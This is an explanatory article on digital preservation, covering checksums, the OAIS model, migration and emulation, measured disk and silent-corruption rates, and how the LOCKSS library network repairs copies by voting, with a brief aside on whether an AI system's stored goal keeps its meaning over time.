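# Digital preservation and the loss of meaning when the bits survive

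## What must survive for stored data to keep its meaning

Digital preservation is the work of keeping digital information usable over decades or longer. Libraries, archives and scientific data centres do most of it, and they have two jobs that people outside the field tend to treat as one. The first is to keep the stored data exactly as it was, and the second is to make sure that somebody can still make sense of it. Abby Smith, in *Preservation*, a survey for humanities scholars, calls these physical preservation and logical preservation. She points out that data can be intact on a disk and still be unreadable because the machine and software that once read it are obsolete.

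People rarely have to notice the difference with paper. A library can leave a well-catalogued book on a shelf in good conditions and expect it to be usable in a hundred years, but digital data, Smith writes, will not survive neglect. A book needs light and a reader who knows the language, while a digital file needs a machine that can read the medium and a program that can interpret the bits. Either the machine or the program can disappear long before the file does.

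### Bits, files, formats and checksums

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. Computers handle bits in groups of eight, called bytes. People usually write a byte as two hexadecimal digits (base 16, where the letters A to F stand for ten to fifteen), so 01000001 becomes 41. A file is a named sequence of bytes that the operating system keeps track of. A format, such as PDF or JPEG, is a set of rules for interpreting those bytes as text, images, numbers or instructions.

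Stored bits can change unnoticed when the medium decays or when hardware or software goes wrong. Archives detect this damage, called bit rot, with checksums. A checksum, or hash, is a short number that a program computes from a whole file. The archive computes one when the file arrives, computes it again later, and compares the two. The simplest kind of checksum adds up the bytes. Bytes with the values 65, 66, 67 and 68 add up to 266, and if the last changes to 69, the sum becomes 267. But swapping two bytes leaves the sum unchanged, so archives use algorithms such as MD5 and SHA-256, which mix every bit into the result. With these, changing any single bit produces a drastically different checksum (Library of Congress, 2014). MD5 is good enough for detecting accidental damage, according to the Digital Preservation Coalition, a charity that supports archives in this work. Stronger algorithms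 matter when somebody might alter a file on purpose and try to hide it.

Bit-level preservation uses checksums, spare copies and regular transfers to fresh media to keep a sequence of bits unchanged, regardless of what the bits represent. Every other kind of preservation depends on it. *Digital preservation strategies*, a workbook chapter for archivists who collect personal papers, recommends keeping copies on different types of media, or on different brands or batches of the same type, so that one manufacturing fault cannot destroy every copy. In *Bit Level Preservation and Long Term Usability*, the Library of Congress promises bit-level preservation for all the inventoried digital content in its permanent collections. It also warns that intact bits may still be impossible to display properly because the format is unknown or obsolete, the original software is unavailable, or a licence forbids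 using that software.

### The layers of a digital object

A photograph on an old disc is stored as physical marks, such as pits in a reflective surface. A drive turns the marks into a sequence of bits. A program written for the format turns the bits into a structured file, with a width, a height and a colour for every point. A person then looks at the screen and sees somebody's grandmother on a beach. At every step, something outside the data does the reading. Here, "interpreter" means whatever turns stored bits into content or behaviour, whether a program, a machine or a person.

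Archivists divide these layers slightly differently. Kenneth Thibodeau, in the Council on Library and Information Resources' *The State of Digital Preservation* (2002), distinguishes a physical object (signs on a medium), a logical object (a unit that software recognises and processes) and a conceptual object (the book, contract or map that people deal with). *Digital preservation strategies* starts at the bitstream. The four layers of marks, bits, structured file and content cover both schemes.

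The rules at one layer reveal little about the rules at the next, so content can survive a complete change in the layers beneath it. Thibodeau printed the opening bytes of his own paper twice, once from the Microsoft Word version and once from the PDF. Both contain the title but otherwise look quite different, yet the right software produces the same paper from either file. Archivists worry about the opposite case, in which the bits survive but the content is lost. If an archive keeps the file of a digital photograph intact but loses the compression algorithm, nobody can output the picture, and Thibodeau would not call the photograph preserved. In his view, an archive can never preserve a digital document as a physical object. It can preserve only the ability to reproduce the document, and it can prove it has done so only by reproducing it.

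In *Digital Objects*, Andy Jackson points out that a user at a screen never works directly with the stored bits, only with a version that software has built in the computer's memory. After an experiment that destroyed a stored image, he could still save the picture again from the image editor GIMP, because GIMP had loaded the whole file. Jackson also observes that the code that loads a format is always different from the code that saves it. A format therefore has no single definition. It is a convention that programs more or less share, and a written specification may not match what any of them does.

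Judging whether content has survived also requires first deciding which of its features are essential, and that depends on what the content is for. Thibodeau's example is a note Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1801. If "Jefferson's writing" means his handwriting, only an image of the note preserves it. If it means his thoughts, a printed transcript is enough, and a page he copied by hand from a book is worthless.

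### Four bytes and four readings

A very small file shows how much the interpreter contributes. It holds four bytes: 41 42 43 44.

| Rule for reading the bytes | Result |
|---|---|
| Text in ASCII, a standard table of character codes | ABCD |
| Whole number, most significant byte first | 1,094,861,636 |
| Whole number, least significant byte first | 1,145,258,561 |
| Number with a fractional part, most significant byte first | 12.14 |

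ASCII assigns the hexadecimal code 41 (65 in decimal) to the letter A, 42 to B, and so on. To read the bytes as a whole number, a program treats each one as a digit in base 256, which gives 65 × 256³ + 66 × 256² + 67 × 256 + 68 = 1,094,861,636. Reading the bytes in reverse order gives 1,145,258,561. The last row uses the common 32-bit layout for numbers with a fractional part. The first bit makes the number positive. The next eight bits hold 130, and the program subtracts 127 from this to get an exponent of 3. The remaining 23 bits give a multiplier of about 1.5177, so the number is 1.5177 × 2³, or about 12.14.

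All four rules are in everyday use. Computers differ in byte order. In lecture slides for a computing course, Mendelsohn (2010) shows a program that prints 4E on his department's machines but may print 1A on others, from the same stored integer. The course notes *Byte Order* explain that plain text is unaffected because each character takes up one byte. If a file mixes text and numbers, someone who checks only the text can therefore miss that the numbers are being misread.

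The checksum is the same in every row of the table because it depends only on the bytes. An archive could verify this file daily for a century, get a match each time, and still give readers the wrong number. A label at the front of the file ("what follows is text") helps in practice, and many formats have one, but the label is also made of bytes that someone has to know how to read.

How the bytes are read also determines how much an error matters. If one bit in the first byte flips, so that 41 becomes 61, the text changes from "ABCD" to "aBCD", which hardly anyone would mind, but the number changes from 12.14 to roughly 220 quintillion.

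Even a reader who has the right rule for decoding the bits, and gets 12.14, may not know whether the number is a temperature, a price or the height of a river in metres. Rusbridge (2007), in *Representation Information*, gives the realistic example of a social science survey saved in the format of the statistics package SPSS. A researcher may have everything needed to open the file but be unable to understand the data without the meanings of the variables or the original questionnaire.

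### OAIS: data, representation information and a community of readers

Most archivists discuss these problems in the vocabulary of one standard, the Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS). The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a standards body for space agencies, developed it, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it as ISO 14721. The current third edition, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (March 2025), replaced the 2012 edition. The standard defines terms and lists an archive's responsibilities, but it doesn't prescribe software or equipment.

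CCSDS (2020), in a draft of the third edition, states the central idea: "Data interpreted using its Representation Information yields Information." Representation information is everything a reader needs, besides the bits, to understand them. For a file of coordinates, it would include the definition of ASCII, the layout of the numbers in the file, and the fact that they are latitudes and longitudes in degrees. CCSDS calls the part about arrangement "structure" and the part about meaning "semantic", and puts such things as software and algorithms under a third heading, "other". It also warns archives against using a working program as an excuse not to write the explanation down, since working software is harder to preserve than documents.

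Representation information is itself data, so it needs representation information of its own. The definition of ASCII, for example, is a document, perhaps a PDF in English. Its reader needs a way to open PDFs and must know English. A reader who doesn't know English needs a dictionary and a grammar in a language they do know. William Kilbride (2018), writing for the Digital Preservation Coalition, remarks that on its face this leads to absurdity, because an archive would have to map all of human knowledge before it could explain a single file.

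OAIS stops the regress by requiring every archive to define a designated community, the group it undertakes to serve. The archive may take for granted whatever that group already knows, its "knowledge base", and has to explain only what the group needs beyond that. *Defining the Designated Community* (Keitel and Mitcham, 2023) gives the example of an archive for geographers, which need not explain mapping software. NASA's archive of space science data defines its community as people with a college-level science degree or equivalent experience. It explicitly leaves out the general public, though anyone may download the data. Kilbride finds this approach uncomfortable in a public institution, since an archive then owes no explanation to people outside the chosen group. Many archives have not yet defined a community. Keitel and Mitcham report that the vast majority of those polled at a 2022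 event on the subject had no definition.

So whether an archive has preserved a file depends partly on who is trying to use it, and those users will change. Rusbridge gives the example of chemists, who share basic concepts that have been fairly stable, but whose sub-disciplines keep adding new ideas and dropping old ones. In theory, an archive of chemical data must add explanation each time a concept goes out of use. Even if the file and its documentation stay the same, information can be lost as fewer readers understand the documentation, and checksums can't detect that loss.

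The third edition offers a kind of test through "preservation objectives", specific things that a member of the community should be able to do with the data. CCSDS gives the example of calculating the density of electrons in the upper atmosphere from archived measurements and comparing the answer with an earlier result, perhaps from when the data first arrived. This is about as close as archivists come to a checksum for meaning, but it takes much more work than an ordinary checksum, covers only the uses somebody thought to list, and needs a competent person to carry it out.

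### Migration and emulation

A format is obsolete when no available software can read it correctly. Archivists disagree about how often that happens but broadly agree on the two main remedies.

Migration means converting a file to a newer format so that current software can read it. An archive might turn old word-processor documents into PDFs, or re-encode text from ASCII to its successor, Unicode. (OAIS uses "migration" more broadly, to include plain copying to new media, and calls a change of encoding a "transformation".) Smith compares migration to translation between languages: each conversion tends to lose something, from layout to more serious matters, and the losses add up. Migration suits plain text and simple tables, but she judges it a poor fit for multimedia. A checksum can't show whether a migration succeeded, because the new file has different bits by design, so the archive has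 to decide which properties of the content mattered and compare those. *Digital preservation strategies* advises also keeping the original bits indefinitely, so that a later archivist can try again.

Emulation leaves the file unchanged and recreates the computing environment it was made for. The archive keeps the original software and runs it on an emulator, a program that imitates the original machine. Where this works, it preserves how a thing behaved as well as what it contained, which matters far more for a computer game than for a letter. The old files' checksums still match, but the emulator needs upkeep, because it is itself software written for a particular machine and will need to be replaced or run on another emulator. When emulation for preservation was still at the research stage, Smith reported doubts that documentation would ever be complete enough to rebuild a machine after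 one or two hundred years. She also worried that readers may find century-old software as hard to use as an untrained reader finds a medieval manuscript.

Some writers on advanced AI claim that error correction could let a system keep its goal unchanged for an extremely long time. The goal would also have to be stored as a goal encoding, which might be a written text, a formula or the numbers in a neural network. If every bit of that encoding survives, does the goal still mean the same thing?

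## Disk drives in service: how often stored bits go wrong

Stored bits do change, though rarely, whereas the claim about stored goals assumes that they never do. Several large operators have counted how often it happens. Their counts suggest that errors are unlikely in a small file kept for ten years, but much more likely in a large collection kept for a hundred.

### How storage media decay

A hard disk records each bit as the direction of magnetisation of a tiny patch of its coating. The head that reads and writes the bits flies a few nanometres above the spinning surface, so a loose particle can cause a scratch, and a head that flies too high writes badly. *Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) describes a customer who had 11,000 drives replaced in October 2006 because a lubricant had broken down and left the heads too far from the disk. Drives also store an error-correcting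 code with the data. These extra bits let them repair small errors and report many of the larger ones.

Tape is magnetic too, but its particles sit in a plastic binder that can absorb moisture and turn sticky or flake off. Tape can still last a long time. According to *A tape I cannot read*, a web page at Rutgers University, Al Kossow of the Computer History Museum recovered a 1973 version of the Unix operating system in December 2025 from a tape that had lain forgotten at the University of Utah for about half a century. He needed specialised equipment to read the raw magnetic signal.

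Flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, holds each bit as electric charge trapped behind a thin insulator. The charge slowly leaks away, and every rewrite wears the insulator and speeds up the leak. David Rosenthal, an engineer at Stanford University Libraries, explains in *Keeping Bits Safe* that flash's error rate therefore depends heavily on how often the cells have been rewritten and how long the data have sat there since. He expected flash to do very well, in principle, with data that an archive writes once and seldom reads.

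The thin layer of metal over the pits in a factory-pressed optical disc can corrode. Recordable discs commonly store data in a dye, which fades with light and heat. Manufacturers have also sold "stone" DVDs that they claimed would last 1,000 years. Rosenthal pointed out that a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) would fill 200,000 of them, and that a lot can go wrong with a stack that big in a century.

### Firmware, cables, memory and processors

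Before data reach the disk, they pass through a processor, memory, an adapter, a cable and the drive's controller, any of which can damage them. Drives and controllers run hundreds of thousands of lines of firmware, the software built into a device. *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008) describes errors that faulty firmware can cause. In a misdirected write, the drive puts data in the wrong place and overwrites something else. In a lost write, the drive reports success without storing the data. One drive model sometimes did this when told to write the contents of its temporary memory to the disk, so the data were lost when the power was switched off and on again.

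A checksum stored beside its block can miss a lost write, because the old data and the old checksum are both still there and match. The systems in the 2008 study therefore also recorded which file each block belonged to and its position in that file. Checking these records exposed wrong blocks on 365 drives.

Processors can also produce wrong results without crashing. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google that factory tests miss at least ten times as many defective chips as the industry's targets allow, across every type of computing chip in data centres. This is a problem for archives because if a faulty processor garbles a file before anyone computes its checksum, the checksum will match the garbled version and every later check will pass. Engineers are still working on ways to catch these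 errors as they happen, including the instruction checks proposed in *ITHICA* (2026).

### How often drives fail outright

Drive makers in the 2000s advertised a mean time to failure of 1,000,000 hours or more. A year has 8,760 hours, so a mean of 1,000,000 hours implies that about 0.88% of drives fail each year. It does not mean that a drive is expected to last 114 years. Schroeder and Gibson compared these claims with replacement records for about 100,000 drives at supercomputing centres and internet companies. Among drives less than five years old, customers replaced an average of 3.01% a year, and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 13.5% across groups of drives.

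A replaced drive has not necessarily failed. One maker reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of the drives customers sent back. Even when cut by 43%, most of the replacement rates were still more than twice what the datasheets implied. Replacements also climbed steadily from the second year on, whereas the industry expected failures to level out after the first year and stay flat until about the fifth.

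Recent drives do better. The cloud storage company Backblaze reported that 1.36% of its 344,196 drives failed in 2025, down from 1.55% in 2024. Doyle (2026), in *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*, put the annual rate for April to June 2026 at 1.73%, from 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives, and called it the highest in quite a while. The average hides large differences between models:

| Drive model | Drives | Average age (months) | Failures in the quarter | Annual rate |
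|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDC 22 TB (WUH722222ALE6L4) | 45,665 | 19 | 63 | 0.55% |
| HGST 12 TB (HUH721212ALE600) | 2,599 | 78 | 7 | 1.08% |
| HGST 12 TB (HUH721212ALN604) | 9,694 | 84 | 180 | 7.63% |
| Seagate 10 TB (ST10000NM0086) | 965 | 102 | 22 | 9.33% |
| Seagate 8 TB (ST8000DM002) | 6,903 | 115 | 38 | 2.46% |

Age matters, but two HGST models of the same size and nearly the same age differ by a factor of seven. The oldest model in the table does much better than one a year younger.

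### How often data change silently

When a drive dies, the operator notices, replaces it and restores the data from another copy. Silent corruption is worse because the drive returns the wrong bits without reporting an error.

Bairavasundaram and colleagues studied how often stored bits go wrong, using logs that Network Appliance (now NetApp) received from its storage systems. The logs covered 1.53 million drives over 41 months from January 2004. These systems use RAID, which spreads data and some redundant information across several drives so that the system can rebuild what one drive loses. The systems verify a checksum each time they read a block. They also "scrub" the drives, reading every block in the background about once every two weeks to check for damage.

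The checksums detected about 400,000 bad blocks that the drives had not reported. These blocks were on only 3,855 drives. They affected 0.86% of the cheaper "nearline" drives and 0.065% of the "enterprise" drives. The system could usually rebuild a bad block from the other drives, but about 8% of the bad blocks were found only while a system was already rebuilding a failed drive, when the data needed to repair them may be gone.

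CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, looked for the same problem in 2007. According to StorageMojo (2007), a blog about data storage, its engineers wrote a test file to more than 3,000 computers every two hours for five weeks and read it back. They found 500 errors on 100 machines. Four-fifths of the errors were damaged 64-kilobyte stretches, which the engineers traced to an incompatibility between one maker's drive firmware and another's controller cards. This bug accounted for nearly all the damaged bytes in the test, and the engineers fixed it by updating 3,000 drives.

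These drives are nearly two decades old, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to those of today's drives. But storage systems still depend on firmware, and the Google report suggests that processors deserve more suspicion than they used to get.

### A petabyte for a century

Many archivists used to say that keeping bits safe was a solved problem. In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2010) proposed testing that belief against a goal he considered easy, keeping one petabyte for a century with a 50% chance that every bit survives.

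A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Suppose each bit behaves like a radioactive atom and flips at random, independently of the others, with the same small chance every year. Its half-life, H, is the time after which it has a 50% chance of having flipped. The chance that one bit survives t years is 2^(−t/H), and the chance that N bits all survive is 2^(−Nt/H). For a petabyte to have a 50% chance of lasting 100 years without a flipped bit, Nt/H has to be 1, so H must be 8 × 10¹⁵ × 100 = 8 × 10¹⁷ years, which is about 60 million times the age of the universe.

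Nobody can wait that long, so a buyer would have to watch a huge number of bits for a short time. Rosenthal imagines filling a thousand such systems, an exabyte in all, and reading everything back after a year. If the systems were just good enough, the buyer should expect about seven flipped bits. (Rosenthal says five, but the model gives 10 × ln 2, or 6.9.)

Suppose the buyer counts ten flips. Systems that just meet the requirement would produce ten or more about one time in six. Systems with half the required half-life, which have only a 25% chance of keeping the petabyte intact, would produce ten or fewer about as often. The buyer needs more data or more time to tell the two apart. Rosenthal estimates that even this inconclusive test would cost ten times as much as the system on sale. The equipment checking for flips would also have to make less than one mistake in 10¹⁹.

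A one-year test also can't detect wear that sets in later. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) reports that 1,708 of 4,707 drives of one notorious 3-terabyte Seagate model failed. According to the curve fitted to those failures, about 1.3% of the drives would fail in their first year, but more than 60% would fail within three. Long records are scarce. *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?* (2026) draws on 1.66 million drive-years of Backblaze data, but only a small share of those drives went into service more than ten years ago. Over a century, an archive would also move its data to new equipment many times, and each move can introduce errors.

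The high reliability figures in sales brochures come from models. Sun Microsystems claimed a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years for one product, while its terms of sale disclaimed any liability for lost data. Rosenthal notes that a mean that high is possible even if three systems in ten lose data in their first year, provided the others last long enough.

Over six months CERN wrote about 9.7 × 10¹⁶ bytes, and roughly one byte in a billion was permanently corrupted. From this, Rosenthal calculated a half-life of at most 2 × 10⁸ years per bit, less than a billionth of the target. His figure is for data in a single storage system. Keeping several copies and repairing them lengthens the half-life, but he doubted that any affordable number of copies would be enough to reach the target.

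The same formula gives small files much better odds. At CERN's rate, a single copy of a 10-kilobyte text would have about a 97% chance of lasting a century unchanged, and checked spare copies would improve on that. If an AI system's goal fits on a few pages, random bit flips are not much of a threat to it. A single copy of a one-terabyte neural network would have practically no chance of lasting that long unchanged, so it would depend entirely on detection and repair.

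### Why copies fail together

The usual case for redundancy relies on multiplying small probabilities. Suppose an archive keeps three copies, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. But if there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a single event, such as a bad software update, destroys every copy at once, the total risk rises to about one in a thousand. A fourth copy would cut the independent part of the risk to one in a hundred million but barely change the total.

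Field data show many drive faults that are not independent. In one NetApp system, 92 drives developed silent corruption. Bairavasundaram and colleagues put the chance of that happening independently at less than one in a trillion, and suspected a shared part such as an adapter. Schroeder and Gibson found that, on one supercomputer, two drives failed within the same hour four times as often as the standard model of independent failures predicts. A RAID system can lose data when drives fail this close together. In late 2025, Backblaze saw a failure rate of 10.29% among 1,073 old drives in the same part of a data centre. Its staff ruled out temperature and suspected vibration.

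For a given amount of damage, however, clustering makes a single copy more likely to escape than the half-life model implies. If the 400,000 bad blocks in the NetApp study had fallen at random, they would have affected about 350,000 drives instead of 3,855. Jackson objects to the model partly for this reason in *Beating Bit-Rot*, a set of draft notes. He argues that the real uncertainty comes from disasters and similar events, which have almost nothing to do with individual bits flipping. Rosenthal accepts that the model is crude, and treats an adequate half-life as necessary but not sufficient. Both seem to be describing the same weakness, which is that the model overstates the risk to one copy and understates the risk to a set of copies that share a cause of failure.

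Many of those shared causes are human. In DSHR's Blog (2007), Rosenthal lists thirteen threats to stored data, including operator error, insider attacks and the failure of the organisation itself. He also cites an estimate from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that operator error caused three-quarters of its data losses over 20 years. An operator who can delete one copy can often delete the rest, and a bug in the software that manages the copies can damage all of them.

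Limited money also makes an archive's copies more likely to fail together. Identical systems are cheaper to buy and run than a mixture, so an archive on a tight budget is more likely to keep copies that share the same bugs. Rosenthal estimated that keeping one more copy of a petabyte on disk indefinitely would cost about $3.5 million at 2008 prices. Each extra copy makes the archive more likely to run out of money, which would put all the copies at risk.

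Zierau, a preservation specialist at the Royal Danish Library, concludes that copies should be kept by different organisations, as well as in different places, because most errors are human. Libraries in the LOCKSS network do this, and they repair damaged copies by polling one another.

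## LOCKSS: how libraries repair each other's copies

LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") is a system developed at Stanford in which many libraries each keep a copy of the same online journals on a cheap computer. The computers regularly compare their copies by voting. If a large majority disagrees with one computer's copy, that computer replaces it with a copy from the majority. The designers published the voting rules and simulations of how well the rules work against random damage and deliberate attack, so LOCKSS is a good case for judging how much copying, checking and repair can achieve.

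### Journals that libraries no longer own

A library that bought a printed journal owned it, and could keep and lend the back volumes after cancelling the subscription. When journals moved to the web in the 1990s, libraries began paying for access to the publisher's copy instead. In 1993 the information scientist Clifford Lynch warned the US government that most electronic licences ran for a fixed period, so a library that did not renew would lose the old issues as well as the new ones (quoted in Rosenthal, 2025, *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture*).

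Victoria Reich, who had helped build Stanford's online journal platform, HighWire Press, explained the problem to Rosenthal on a hike. He replied, "I can build a system that works the way paper does." According to the LOCKSS Program's *History*, they founded the programme in 1999, tested the software with more than 50 libraries from 2000 to 2002, and released it for regular use in 2004.

Rosenthal wanted to copy two strengths of the paper system. Many libraries held the same volume, so losing one copy hardly mattered, and nobody controlled all the copies, so tampering was difficult. When the US government wanted to withdraw a printed document, it had to ask the librarians who held it, in a network of more than 1,000 libraries, to take it off the shelves. The government can remove a document from its own website without involving anybody else.

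In LOCKSS, each library runs a "box", an ordinary computer that saves pages from the websites of journals the library subscribes to, with the publishers' permission. If a publisher's site later fails to supply a page, the box gives the reader its own copy. Readers rarely see these copies, so the library can't rely on readers to notice damage, and the boxes have to check for it.

### Distrust storage, keep no lasting secrets, change slowly

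Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) set out the voting procedure and the principles behind it in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*. They assumed that no cheap storage, including write-once discs, is reliable over decades. In the test network, the recordable CD that held the LOCKSS software caused the vast majority of errors. Libraries couldn't afford expensive storage, but in 2003 a PC costing less than $1,000 could hold about 210 years' worth of the largest journal the team had found, at under $5 for each year of the journal. Rosenthal bet that, on a limited budget, data survive better in many cheap, unreliable copies than in one expensive, durable copy.

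The second principle was to avoid long-term secrets. Many security systems depend on a private key that has to stay private for as long as the system runs. Over several decades a key is likely to leak, and recovering from a leak is very hard. A library also can't protect a key the way it protects a journal, by spreading copies around the world and comparing them. LOCKSS boxes therefore use each encryption key for a single poll and then discard it.

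The third was to change slowly. An archive never needs to alter its holdings in a hurry, so the design makes every operation laborious and limits how often anything can change. An attacker has to wait for other people's boxes to call polls, no matter how many computers he owns, and the delay gives their operators time to notice a problem.

The designers also gave boxes no lasting credit for good behaviour, since an attacker could behave well for years and then cheat once when it mattered. They assumed attackers would be strong, because journals contain material that powerful people may want to change or suppress.

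### How a poll works

Boxes vote on an "archival unit", normally one year of a journal. In the version Maniatis and colleagues simulated, each box calls a poll on each unit at random times, about once every three months.

1. The caller picks 20 boxes at random from a list of those it has recently dealt with and invites them to vote. It sets up a temporary encryption key with each one. A box that is free to take part replies with a random number, called a challenge.
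2. The caller carries out a long calculation based on each challenge and sends the result as proof of its effort. If hashing the unit once takes two minutes, this calculation takes 800 seconds for each voter. The voter can check the result in 200 seconds.
3. Each voter nominates other boxes that hold the same unit. The caller asks some of these to vote too, but ignores their votes when deciding the result. Those that agree with the final version may vote in its later polls.
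4. Each voter hashes its own copy of the unit together with more proof of effort, all of it dependent on the challenge, and sends the hashes as its vote. This takes about 600 seconds.
5. The caller repeats the hashing on its own copy, compares the results, and counts the votes for and against.

Because the challenge is new each time, a voter has to read the whole unit again and can't send an old hash of a copy that it has since lost or damaged. The deliberate extra work means an attacker would need a lot of computing to swamp the network with bogus polls, or to invent thousands of boxes and keep them all active. A poll with 20 voters takes the caller about six hours of computing, which would be far too long for most online services but does no harm in an archive.

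The count needs a quorum of at least 10 valid votes. Without it, the caller makes no decision and calls another poll. With a quorum, up to three dissenters don't affect the result. For a poll with 12 valid votes, the rule works out like this:

| Votes matching the caller's copy | Votes against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 0 to 3 | The caller keeps its copy |
| 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | The caller raises an alarm |
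| 0 to 3 | 9 to 12 | The caller treats its copy as damaged and seeks a repair |

Suppose 11 of the 12 votes go against the caller's copy. The caller picks one of those 11 boxes at random and requests its copy. If the copy doesn't match the vote that box cast, the caller discards it. Otherwise, the caller recounts the votes using the new copy. If all 11 boxes held the same version, the new count is 11 to 1 in favour and the poll ends. If the original vote had split 6 to 6, the caller would have changed nothing and alerted a human, who would contact the other libraries and examine the differences between their copies.

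A box sends a repair only to a box that has shown, by an agreeing vote, that it held the same unit, so nobody can use the repair system to obtain a journal they never had. This restriction mattered a great deal to publishers.

### Simulating random damage

LOCKSS can treat close votes this cautiously because random damage rarely produces them. Healthy boxes agree with each other, so a damaged box usually disagrees with almost all the others. Maniatis and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 boxes for 20 years. When each box suffered undetected damage about once every five years, the network raised one false alarm every 44 days in the worst case, or about one per box every 120 years.

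A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If damage strikes a box every five years and the box polls every three months, about 2.5% of boxes have a damaged copy at any moment. The chance that at least four of 20 voters are damaged is about 1 in 700. At four polls a year, a healthy box would have a false alarm about once every 180 years.

Real damage was much rarer. In more than 200 machine-years of testing, the team saw only one box whose undetected errors affected polls. At one such error per 200 machine-years, the same calculation puts the chance of a false alarm below one in a billion polls. But it assumes that boxes fail independently, and disk failures often cluster. A contested poll would therefore be a sign that many copies had changed for a common reason, such as a software bug or an attack.

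### Simulating an attacker with a third of the boxes

The simulated attacker wants to replace an article with his own version without setting off an alarm. He has unlimited computing power, can invent as many boxes as he likes, and knows the voting rules exactly. He starts by taking over a share of the 1,000 boxes. His boxes vote honestly until a poll includes enough of them to win by a landslide. Then they vote for the false version and offer it as a repair.

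Such polls are uncommon. In a poll with 12 votes, the attacker needs at least nine. If a third of the boxes on the caller's list are his, the chance of getting nine or more is about 0.4%, but if half are, it rises to about 7%. So the attacker waits up to 20 years while his boxes nominate one another and fill other boxes' lists. To slow him down, each box also adds to its list some boxes run by institutions its librarians know personally. The designers call this "churn", and in the main simulations these additions were up to 10% of the list after each poll.

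An attacker who started with less than 8% of the boxes never filled 40% of the places on other boxes' lists within 20 years. One who started with 8% needed more than 16 years to fill that many, and another year of attacking to damage a further 0.8% of the copies. The designers counted damage as irrecoverable if more than half of all copies were bad, including those on the attacker's own boxes. Attackers who started with up to 34% of the boxes never caused irrecoverable damage, and those who started with 35% to 40% caused it in at most 12% of runs.

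Readers were also fairly safe from the rest of the attack. An attacker who started with 34% of the boxes and voted patiently for years raised a reader's chance of getting a bad copy by only 2.7 percentage points. But the boxes he already controlled could give readers bad copies from the start, and voting can't prevent that.

The designers ran each combination of settings only 11 times, so "never" means it didn't happen in those runs. The threshold also depended on churn. When boxes added fewer familiar institutions (4% of the list instead of 10%), irrecoverable damage became possible once the attacker held about 23% of the boxes. The designers also acknowledged that they hadn't shown their attacker's strategy to be the best available.

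A different attacker was much more effective, using about 60 hostile boxes to waste the time of 1,000 loyal ones. This could stop the loyal boxes from completing their polls, which would leave ordinary damage unrepaired. Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues (2005) described several defences against such attacks in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*.

The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker can seize only part of the network. Maniatis and colleagues assumed that libraries would run several independently written versions of the software, so that a flaw in one would leave the others safe. In his 2025 lecture, Rosenthal admits that this never happened. A box had to do so many complicated things besides voting that nobody else wrote a complete alternative, and Stanford did the vast majority of the programming. A flaw in that shared software could put every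 box at risk at once, and no voting rule can protect the copies if every box is compromised.

### LOCKSS and CLOCKSS in 2025 and 2026

Several networks now use the LOCKSS software. In the Global LOCKSS Network, each library keeps the journals and books it subscribes to. The LOCKSS Program said in August 2026 that this network had "80 libraries and counting". The largest network is CLOCKSS, a closed archive that publishers and libraries govern jointly. In May 2026 CLOCKSS listed 64 million journal articles and 571,545 books from 829 publishers, held at 12 sites around the world.

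CLOCKSS keeps each publication closed until it becomes unavailable elsewhere, then opens it to everyone. It has opened 82 titles this way, including *Heterocycles*, a chemistry journal that began in 1973 and abruptly stopped publishing in 2023. The journal also vanished from its publisher's website, so even current subscribers lost access. In June 2024 Stanford and the University of Edinburgh put all 106 volumes online from their CLOCKSS copies. This recovery is better evidence that the system works than any simulation, although it tested how well the system keeps copies more than it tested the voting.

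CLOCKSS's polls, as it described them in about 2014, differ somewhat from the 2003 design. A vote contains a separate hash for every file in the unit, so the caller can replace one damaged file without fetching the rest. The caller also checks each file against the checksum it recorded when it first stored the file. Each box polled each unit about every 100 days, so with 12 boxes, some copy of each unit was checked about every eight days. In a 59-day sample of more than 40,000 completed polls, the overwhelming majority ended in complete agreement, and the exceptions probably involved boxes still collecting files.

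When auditors asked to see a repair, the staff set up five boxes with made-up content and damaged one file on one of them. The other four voted against the damaged file. The box with the damaged file fetched a replacement from one of the voters, counted the votes again and found complete agreement.

The boxes in CLOCKSS identify each other with digital certificates, so the network doesn't use the defences against invented boxes. But certificates depend on private keys, and the 2003 design was meant to work without keys that had to stay secret for long. CLOCKSS is also centrally managed, which its own threat review lists as a possible route for attacks and mistakes. To limit the damage, the programmers left out any code that could delete or overwrite stored files, and after an initial period only staff at the host institution can change a box's operating system.

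The need for money has also pushed the networks towards central control. The original LOCKSS network let anyone join or leave. Don Waters of the Mellon Foundation, which helped to fund the programme, was clear that grants couldn't sustain it in the long term. He provided a matching grant to help it switch to funding from its users, and it began to require permission to join so that it could make sure they paid. Reich said in the 2025 lecture that publishers provide 70% of CLOCKSS's income and libraries 30%. According to Alicia Wise, its executive director, the gap is widening.

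In July 2026 the programme began moving both large networks to rewritten software, according to the LOCKSS Program's *LOCKSS 1.79 and LOCKSS 2.0-beta2 Now Available*. The biggest boxes hold hundreds of millions of files and hundreds of terabytes of data, and the engineers spent most of two years making the move practical at that size. The LOCKSS Program's *LOCKSS Primer* explains that the rules for polling and repair remain the same, so old and new boxes can vote together during the move.

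### What a vote establishes

A successful poll shows that the caller's copy matches the copies on nearly all the boxes that voted, but not that the copy is complete. If every box failed to collect the same article, their copies would still match. The July 2026 software fixed a bug that could make a failed collection look successful, according to the LOCKSS Program's *Release Notes*. Voting can't reliably catch a mistake like that, so LOCKSS has other checks. The LOCKSS Program's *LOCKSS Plugin Concepts* describes one that tests whether a collection contains anything substantial or only, say, tables of contents. CLOCKSS staff also look through samples by eye.

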